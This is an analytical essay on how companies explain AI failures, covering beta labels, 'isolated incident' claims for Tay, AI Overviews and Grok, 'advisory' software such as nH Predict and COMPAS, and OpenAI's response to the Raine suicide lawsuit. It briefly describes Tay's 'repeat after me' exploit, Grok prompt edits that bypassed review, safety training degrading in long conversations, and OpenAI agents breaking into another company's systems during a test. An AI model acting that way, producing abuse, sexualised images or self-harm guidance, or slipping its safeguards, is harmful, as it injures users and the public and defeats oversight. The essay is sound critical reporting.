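That would be a good argument for a trial with users who already knew the law, but the city built MyCity for people who didn't, and they were the least likely to spot a wrong answer. If they had to check everything with a lawyer, the chatbot saved them very little. The chatbot also undercut its own notice. When The Markup's reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. Its mistakes could also hurt tenants and waiters, who would never have seen the notice.

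Adams was right that public use reveals faults, as it did with this chatbot. Once the city knew which subjects the chatbot got wrong, it could have blocked questions about them and linked to the written rules instead. In January 2026, more than two years into the beta, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut the chatbot down to save money.

### Notices on chatbots and search answers

Most AI companies no longer call their main products betas, but they still display a standing notice that tells users to expect errors. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Google puts a similar line under AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. The company said in 2025 that AI Overviews reached two billion people a month, which is too many for the product to be usefully called a trial.

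Warnings can still help a company win in court. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a fabricated allegation that Walters had embezzled money. The journalist knew ChatGPT made errors, checked the claim and never published it. Partly because of OpenAI's warnings, the judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters himself had accepted no warning, but defamation depends on what the reader understands, so a warning to the reader could defeat his claim.

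The argument that a warning prompts users to check an AI answer fits a sceptical journalist better than someone searching for a local business. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over an AI Overview that wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the firm. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If so, those customers believed the answer despite the warning. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal did not expect the customer to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the airline's website.

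Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, has displayed a notice in the chat window that everything the characters say is made up. The notice is honest and useful, but it doesn't address the danger of emotional dependence, because a teenager can become dependent on a character while knowing it isn't real. The characters could also insist that they were human. The company agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, so no jury has decided how far the notice protected it from liability.

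### What a label would need to disclose

A beta label counts as disclosure if it tells users something that could change what they do. It should therefore list the known failures and how often they happen. New York could have published the share of test questions, by subject, on which MyCity gave unlawful advice. Tesla could have told drivers that Autosteer sometimes followed lines into exits, and how often drivers had to correct it. Companies can fairly object that these rates change with every update, depend on test conditions and are unknown at launch. Even so, a dated figure for a named version, or an admission that nobody has measured the rate, would be more useful than the word "beta".

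A beta label should identify who is exposed to the risk, including people who will never use the product. Pedestrians can't consent by clicking a box, so someone else has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. California requires a permit before a company tests an automated driving system on public roads, but Tesla has classed the software in its customers' cars as driver assistance, which does not need a permit.

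Finally, a trial needs an end date, by which the company publishes its findings and then removes the label, narrows the release or withdraws the product. Drug trials work roughly like this. Researchers tell participants about known side effects and limit how many can join, and an independent committee can often stop a trial early.

Publishing a list of failures could help a company defend itself in lawsuits, though its lawyers may worry that the list would help the people suing. A carmaker that had told a driver "this system has steered into exit ramps" could argue more convincingly that he accepted that risk than one that had told him only that the software was in beta.

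## Calling the failure an exception

A company that labels a product a beta tells users to expect faults, but after an incident, companies often argue that the fault was too unusual to judge the product by. They attribute it to something rare or external, such as an odd question, a software bug, an attacker or an employee who broke the rules. This excuse is a version of Scott and Lyman's plea of accident, or of scapegoating when the company blames someone in particular.

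Calling a failure an exception is often accurate but incomplete. In the 1982 Tylenol poisonings, the trigger, or the event that set off the harm, was a poisoner's tampering. The tampering also depended on a condition already in place, which was that anyone could open a bottle, pull a capsule apart and put it back. Despite the tamper-resistant packaging that followed, another poisoned capsule killed a woman in New York State in 1986, and the company stopped selling capsules over the counter. Blaming only the poisoner would have been accurate both times, but it would have left out the weakness that the company eventually removed.

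"Isolated" is a claim about frequency, so a company needs evidence of frequency to support it:

1. It knows the denominator, that is, the system's exposure.
2. It has searched for similar cases instead of waiting for complaints.
3. The failure has not recurred since the fix, over enough use for a recurrence to show.

On the day of an incident, a company may have none of this, but it can still say that it knows of one case and is looking for others.

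### Tay's attackers

When its chatbot Tay began tweeting abuse in March 2016, Microsoft first said only that it was "making some adjustments", according to Fortune (2016). In a longer account quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, then wrote that Microsoft had run user studies and stress tests, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. He also admitted a "critical oversight", and PCWorld quotes him as taking "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

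Lee named the attack as the trigger and conceded that Tay had a vulnerability, but he never described the vulnerability. PCWorld reported a common theory that users who told Tay "repeat after me" could make it say a phrase and also learn it. If that is right, the attack took no skill, and the vulnerability was a feature that any user could have found.

Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China that had not suffered such abuse. Motherboard found it odd that Microsoft had overlooked Twitter's reputation for abusive language. XiaoIce had earned its good record with different users on a much more heavily policed internet, so that record was the wrong basis for judging a launch on Twitter.

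Because Microsoft withdrew Tay, nobody can say whether the failure would have recurred, and how often it might have done so became much less important. Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on later that month, but soon took it down again after more strange tweets. Lee's account is better than most excuses of this kind because he accepted that Microsoft should have foreseen the attack, but he didn't explain the oversight, so other developers could learn little from it.

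### Google's uncommon queries

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and people soon shared answers that recommended eating a small rock a day and using glue to keep cheese on pizza. A spokesperson said the mistakes came from "generally very uncommon queries", Wccftech reported. In a longer post, *AI Overviews*, Google explained that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. The web had almost no serious writing on the question, which Google calls a data void, and the software had picked up a satirical article republished on a geological software firm's website.

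Google had a fair case for calling the failure an exception. It said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some showing dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy. It also addressed the underlying weakness, which was that the software would answer a question even when its only source was a joke. Google said it had improved its detection of nonsensical questions and limited its use of satire and forum posts.

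But uncommon queries together make up a substantial share of searches. Google has long said that about 15% of each day's searches are ones it has never seen before. At five trillion searches a year, that is about two billion a day.

In its post, Google reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers answers that were harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, but not answers that were only inaccurate. On accuracy, Google said only that AI Overviews were on par with featured snippets, an older search feature, and gave no figure for either.

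In April 2026, The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* described an outside test in which Oumi, an AI start-up working for the New York Times, ran 4,326 searches from a standard set of factual questions. AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Google said the study had "serious holes", and the test questions do differ from what people usually type.

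The newspaper estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, according to beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*. The estimate is too high because it holds only if every search produces an AI Overview. But a tenth of it would still be about five million wrong answers an hour, far too many to call isolated errors.

Some of the errors concern ordinary questions. In January 2026 the Guardian found that AI Overviews gave misleading information about liver function tests, which could lead seriously ill people to think they were healthy. Google removed some of the summaries (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). But slightly reworded versions of the same questions could still bring up a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

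Neither part of Google's 2024 explanation applies here, because asking for the normal range of a liver test is neither nonsensical nor rare, and the web has plenty of good material on it. Google also wrote that year that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, but it seems to have done little more than that in this case.

### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs a chatbot, Grok, that answers posts on his social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Gizmodo, xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the instructions the model receives with every user message.

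xAI also disclosed the condition. Its review process for such changes "was circumvented in this incident", it wrote in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In other words, one insider could change what Grok told the public without anyone checking. The company promised to tighten its reviews, publish Grok's prompts and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

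Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not reveal what had happened to the staff involved. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a junior engineer had got around the review or a senior person had ignored it. They had some reason to ask, since Musk had himself accused South Africa's leaders of pushing for genocide against white people, SpaceDaily reported. That doesn't show that he had anything to do with the change. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when someone had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

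On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which attributed the failure partly to users. On 12 July xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) reported that xAI traced the problem to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and called the update "independent of the underlying language model". The update brought back old instructions and ran for 16 hours.

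xAI later published the instructions behind the technical-sounding phrase "code path," and Willison (2025) reproduces them. Its engineers had run ablations, tests that remove one part at a time to see which part matters, and identified three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct," and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Companies rarely publish such a specific diagnosis, and outsiders could try the same lines on other models.

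Under this diagnosis, the cause still came from xAI, since somebody at the company wrote the old instructions and once thought them suitable. The claim that the model played no part is doubtful too, because three lines about tone can bring out praise of Hitler only if the model has already learned it. According to Maginative, Musk wrote on the day of the apology that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through its prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was describing the general difficulty of steering Grok between two extremes, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the company's statement.

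Whether the July failure was a recurrence depends on how broadly one defines the failure. The more useful test is whether one fix would have prevented all three incidents. In February, May and July, a change to Grok's instructions reached the public before anyone had caught its effects, and trying each change on a sample of real posts would probably have exposed all three problems. Under a narrower definition, July was not a recurrence, because the first two incidents were unauthorised edits and the third was a faulty update, but a company can always define an incident so narrowly that it never recurs. The monitoring team promised in May either was not working by July or failed to stop the update for 16 hours.

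### Grok's images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports estimates that Grok made and posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

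This time the company blamed its users. On 3 January X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The account did not apologise for what Grok could do, as Ars Technica observed in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). From 15 January, new terms of service made users responsible for the AI content they create.

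On 14 January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, ForkLog reported. He said Grok makes images only on request and refuses illegal requests, and he blamed unexpected results on hacking. By then, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, had found what it called criminal images of children aged 11 to 13, apparently made with Grok. The two statements may not strictly conflict, because Musk mentioned only naked images and an image can be illegal without full nudity. But his post gave readers little sign that the charity had found anything.

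X was right that people who ask for such images are to blame, and many were probably committing crimes. One X user went further and compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for what someone writes. Musk's defence undermines that comparison, because a pen can't refuse. If Grok turns down some requests, xAI decides which ones, and the users' requests produced these images only because of where xAI had set the limits.

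Those limits were product decisions. xAI had given Grok a "spicy mode" with fewer restrictions on adult content than its competitors had, according to Mexico Business News' *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown*. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

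Hacking can't explain the scale either. Computer Weekly reported that AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from the last week of December. Of the images in its sample that showed people, 53% showed them in "minimal attire". This shows that Grok was routinely making revealing pictures, though the figure isn't a rate of abuse because some of those images may have been harmless.

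On 14 January, X announced a fix that blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Reporters from the Guardian and Reuters soon obtained sexualised images anyway, the Guardian through a separate tool called Grok Imagine, according to LBC. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on the platform. On its own, that report is weaker evidence that the fix failed, because users may have made the fakes before January's change.

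Blaming users did not satisfy regulators. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the "avalanche" of images shocking and began an investigation. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal case on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) welcomed the fix but said it still wanted answers about "what went wrong". X had replied to Ofcom's first questions by 9 January. That reply may be X's fullest early account, but Ofcom refused a public request to see it.

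According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case. Its investigation therefore concerns X's duties as a platform, and xAI, which set Grok's limits, does not have to answer in it. In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cited findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok still made sexualised images even when users specified that the subjects had not consented. The European Commission's investigation was still undecided in early December.

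### "Went rogue" and "hallucinated"

Sometimes the supposed exception is the machine itself, which "went rogue" or "hallucinated". Even apologies can be attributed to the machine. KOST 103.5's headline credited the July apology to the chatbot, although xAI had written "we deeply apologize".

Making the system the subject of a sentence is often accurate. Nobody at Microsoft or xAI typed the offensive posts, and when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, writing that OpenAI's staff had done it would have been misleading. But such a sentence leaves out the people who decided to release the system. "Rogue" also implies that the system was sound until it went wrong. "Hallucinate" suggests a passing disorder, although a language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. Since people judge a brand less harshly for an algorithm's mistake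 than for an employee's, a company has little reason to correct this wording.

To reassure the public, Google wrote that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" because they draw on top search results, and that their errors usually come from misreading a query or a web page. Engineers need to distinguish hallucination from misreading because the two have different remedies, but the distinction makes no difference to someone who followed advice to put glue on a pizza.

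A company can describe what its system did and also say who released it and after what checks. "Grok praised Hitler" is true, but it leaves out that xAI put an update into service at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and left it running for 16 hours. xAI published the time and the faulty lines, but not who had approved the update or what tests it had passed.

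## Saying the software only advises

Companies that supply or use scoring and matching software often argue that it only makes a recommendation and a person decides, so that person is responsible for any error. This plays down the software's role, whereas calling a chatbot "rogue" makes the machine the focus.

The argument depends on whether the person could realistically have decided otherwise. An outsider can judge that by asking how often reviewers reject the tool's advice, what their employer tells them about the tool, and whether rejecting its advice harms their careers. Frequent agreement proves little, since a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate tool. What reviewers do when the tool is wrong matters more. If the reviewers work for the company making the argument, an error blamed on them is still the company's error, as it was with Uber's test driver.

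### nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It bases the estimate on the records of about six million earlier patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the government's health cover for older Americans. He broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurer, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors.

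The company's spokesperson told Becker's that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and is "used as a guide" to the care a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). According to a February 2026 court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, about 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients who are already in a facility. They can approve more days but cannot refuse them. They refer cases they are unsure about to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. Only these physicians can deny coverage, and the company maintains that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

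In the same filing, however, UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of a patient's next review. The coordinator has the final say on that date. But a patient can lose cover only on a day when someone reviews the case, so the tool can affect who loses cover, and when, without making the decision. STAT, a health news site, described an 85-year-old woman, Frances Walter, whom the algorithm expected to be ready to go home in 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, according to the article reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealthcare, and a single case can't show how often payment stops on the predicted date.

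STAT also reported that naviHealth set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who did not follow the projections risked dismissal (Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*). A target for the average stay doesn't force every decision, because one long stay can offset a short one. But the threat of dismissal is hard to reconcile with the word "guide". It also affected the coordinators, who choose the review dates and refer patients to the physicians, and the company's description of the physicians' independence doesn't address that pressure.

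UnitedHealth has not published how often patients' stays differ from the prediction. Internal documents on another of its tools suggest that software can change what human reviewers decide. In 2021 a company committee considered a model that separated treatment requests the insurer could approve automatically from those that needed human review. In tests, clinicians worked faster with the model and denied more requests, according to minutes cited in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The minutes attributed the extra denials to evidence reviewers had previously missed. If that is right, the tool changed reviewers' decisions for the better.

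The subcommittee also found that UnitedHealthcare initially refused 1.4% of requests for nursing facility admission in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The report does not establish that nH Predict caused the rise. A January 2022 presentation described a coordinator using the tool "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare replied that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

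The company says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that in June 2024 naviHealth still refused 14% of the requests it handled for various insurers, a higher rate than that of other contractors or insurers' own staff. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. The continued refusals support UnitedHealth's claim that software was not deciding requests, but the reversals mean that its human reviewers were getting many decisions wrong. UnitedHealth trains and employs those reviewers, so it is also responsible for their errors.

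The 97% is not an error rate for all refusals, because patients appealed only 18% of refusals across the 19 insurers in the study. They probably appealed the ones they were most likely to win, and some appeals may have succeeded because of new paperwork. Insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals, or about 17% of all refusals. The share of wrong refusals could be much higher than 17%, since nobody re-examined the rest. The "90% error rate" that news stories and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict has the same weakness. Potter explains that it comes from the plaintiffs' complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, when only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

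The lawsuit may never decide whether Lokken needed more care. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He left two contract claims, which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about nH Predict's design, including whether its makers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, and about how coordinators are paid, evaluated and disciplined (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). She did not require the source code or the underlying data, and she left for later whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

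Those records could show how much freedom the coordinators had. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and required the case to be ready for trial about a year later. In September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a new defence and told the parties to propose new dates. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the new defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved.

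### "An investigative lead only"

Suppliers of facial recognition software usually tell police to treat a match as a lead, not an identification. In 2019 the Michigan State Police searched a photo database for a man who had stolen watches from a Detroit shop the year before, and the software returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. The report sent to Detroit's police carried a prominent warning that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

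A detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the shop's video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The police had not asked where he was on the day of the theft. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

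The human check the police had added wasn't independent of the software. The software looks for the faces most similar to the suspect's, so an innocent person it finds will probably look more like the suspect than anyone else in the line-up. The contractor was therefore likely to repeat the software's mistake. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, said in 2020 that the technology on its own would misidentify people about 96% of the time. If he was right, officers had to reject nearly every suggestion, and a warning at the top of the page was a weak way to ensure that.

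Most of the blame belongs to Detroit's police, who ignored an accurate warning from the state police. But DataWorks Plus, which supplied the system, told the New York Times that it did not formally measure the software's accuracy or bias. Telling officers to be careful is less useful if nobody can tell them how often the leads are wrong.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Officers may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one without independent evidence. The department must train its officers and audit every case since 2017 in which it used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years, so a judge can check whether officers treated a result as "only a lead". The warning on the state police's report did not provide for such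 a check.

### Software that answers customers directly

Sometimes no human reviews the software's output before it harms someone. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference and offered him a $200 voucher instead.

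Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, not the airline, described this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned in February 2024 that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had also given no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

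The airline's argument would have left Moffatt with nobody to claim from, because a chatbot has no money and cannot explain itself to a tribunal. Even if a human agent had made the mistake, the airline would normally have been liable, since companies are responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to most customer-service chatbots.

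Developers can try to pass responsibility to their customers in a similar way. Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, alleges that it screened him out because of his race, age and disability. Workday replies that employers make the hiring decisions. Mobley says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. That timing makes human review unlikely, though a simple filter set by the employer could have produced the rejection. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

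### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

A developer may instead dispute that its software made the error, and sometimes it has a good case. COMPAS, made by a company then called Northpointe, scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 44.9% of Black defendants but only 23.5% of white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Among those with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

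Both sets of figures were correct. ProPublica was comparing error rates, which start from what people did and ask how COMPAS had scored them. Northpointe was comparing predictive value, which starts from the score and asks what people went on to do. An invented example shows how the two can diverge:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
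| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled high risk but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Predictive value | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

The high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive it. The software also misses 40% of the reoffenders in each group. To raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, it would have to wrongly label 32 people in that group high risk instead of 8. Of the 44 people it labelled high risk, 12 would then reoffend, so the predictive value would fall to 27%.

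The false positive rates differ because the groups reoffend at different rates, which statisticians call base rates. If p is the base rate, V the predictive value and M the share of reoffenders whom the software misses, the false positive rate is p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M). When two groups have the same V and M but a different p, their false positive rates must differ unless the predictions are perfect. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this result in a paper on COMPAS. In Broward County, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so no adjustment to an imperfect score could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe on every measure.

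Northpointe was therefore right that unequal error rates do not by themselves show that a score misjudges one group, but it had not shown that the system was fair. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about the risk of a false label. Choosing between these priorities is a policy question that a developer can't settle by picking a statistic. The data also recorded new charges rather than new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, that inflates their measured reoffending and distorts both sides' calculations.

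COMPAS also shows that a reviewer can defer to software without pressure from an employer. A Wisconsin judge saw Paul Zilly's high COMPAS scores, rejected a plea deal of a year in jail for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, and sentenced him to two years in prison. Northpointe's founder later testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, and the judge cut the term to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

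### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He said Apple's customer service staff had told him it was "just the algorithm". Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and decided the limits, denied considering gender. But a lender that ignores gender can still disadvantage women if it relies on information closely related to gender.

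New York's Department of Financial Services reported in March 2021 that it had examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar terms. Many couples who complained had assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal limits. But lenders are allowed to judge each spouse's own credit history, and someone who has only used a partner's card often has less of it.

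So Goldman's denial was right, and the regulator had tested the outcomes as well as the inputs. But the regulator faulted Goldman and Apple for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, because applicants had struggled to learn why they had received their credit limits or how to challenge them. If staff could have told Heinemeier Hansson's wife the reasons for her limit, she would have had something specific to dispute.

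In October 2024 a federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found another fault in the arrangement between the two companies. It said that Apple had failed to send Goldman tens of thousands of customers' disputes about card charges, and that Goldman had mishandled many of those it did receive. It ordered Apple to pay $25 million and Goldman about $65 million.

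## Public sympathy and legal defence after chatbot deaths

When someone dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the family usually wants an explanation, as Apple Card applicants did for their credit limits, but it also wants the company to acknowledge any part it played. Company lawyers normally advise against that, so the company tends to express sympathy in public and, a few months later, give a much less sympathetic account in court.

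### Full and partial apologies

Writers on apology divide it up in different ways, but four parts cover most of their lists:

- The company names the harm and the people who suffered it.
- It admits its own part and accepts that it acted wrongly.
- It offers some repair, such as money, information or a change to the product.
- It makes a promise that an outsider can check.

A partial apology leaves out the admission, as condolences do.

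Partial apologies can make injured people less willing to settle. In 2003 the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked people to imagine that a cyclist had knocked them down and then offered to settle. With no apology, 52% would have accepted the money. A full apology raised that to 73%, while a partial apology that expressed only sympathy lowered it to 35%. The injury was imaginary and the wrongdoer was one person, so the figures may not apply to a company and a bereaved family.

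Companies still prefer to express sympathy without admitting fault, partly because of the rules of evidence. American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own public statements against it. California makes an exception for expressions of sympathy to accident victims and their families, but not for a statement of fault, even in the same letter. Courts also usually refuse to treat a later safety fix as proof of earlier negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. A statement that combines condolences with news of improvements is therefore fairly safe, although California does not apply the rule about fixes to strict product liability claims, where the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Insurers often forbid policyholders to admit liability without permission, and when a company faces dozens of similar suits, one admission could help every plaintiff.

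Admitting fault isn't always expensive. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. Hospitals can also often find out within weeks what their staff did wrong, while an AI company may sincerely doubt that its chatbot caused a death.

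### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT had isolated their son from the people close to him, and calls the suit the first of its kind against the company. OpenAI told reporters that it was "deeply saddened by Mr. Raine's passing" (Fortune, 2025).

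OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam. But it also said that in long conversations, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI added that its filters had sometimes rated content as less serious than it was and failed to block it.

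This admission was unusually useful because parents and other developers could act on it. It also came close to what the Raines alleged. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time" but did not say when. If it knew before April 2025, the Raines could argue that it should have warned parents.

Some of OpenAI's promises were easy to check because they concerned features that users could see. A week later, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that parental controls would arrive within a month, and they did. In August it had also raised the idea of letting users name someone for ChatGPT to alert in a crisis, and it launched this feature, Trusted Contact, in May 2026. The promise to strengthen safeguards in long conversations is harder to judge. Also in May, OpenAI reported that giving the model summaries of safety-relevant context had improved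 its safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, but it ran that test itself.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for any eulogies from Adam's memorial and a list of everyone who attended. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the request harassment. The request did not match the tone of the company's public statements, though lawyers have a legitimate reason to look for people who could testify about a person's state of mind.

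OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November. It argued that if anything could be said to have caused the death, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted by LexisNexis). It said its terms of use barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what others post. According to NBC News, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

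The word "unforeseeable" is hard to defend. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT since early 2023 to respond to people who wrote about harming themselves, so it had foreseen such conversations. In October it had also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The terms of use are not a much stronger defence, because minors can usually cancel their contracts under California law, and a teenager in crisis is unlikely to be deterred by one.

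In California, a defendant risks losing any defence it leaves out of its answer, so lawyers list every defence they might need later, including ones that are hard to reconcile. The claim that Adam got around the safeguards may have some basis, although his parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested how to do so.

OpenAI's public post from the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), was gentler than its court response. In it, OpenAI offered the family its "deepest sympathies" for "their unimaginable loss". OpenAI wrote that the court response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances" and supplied context missing from the complaint. The post did not mention misuse, the terms of use or Section 230.

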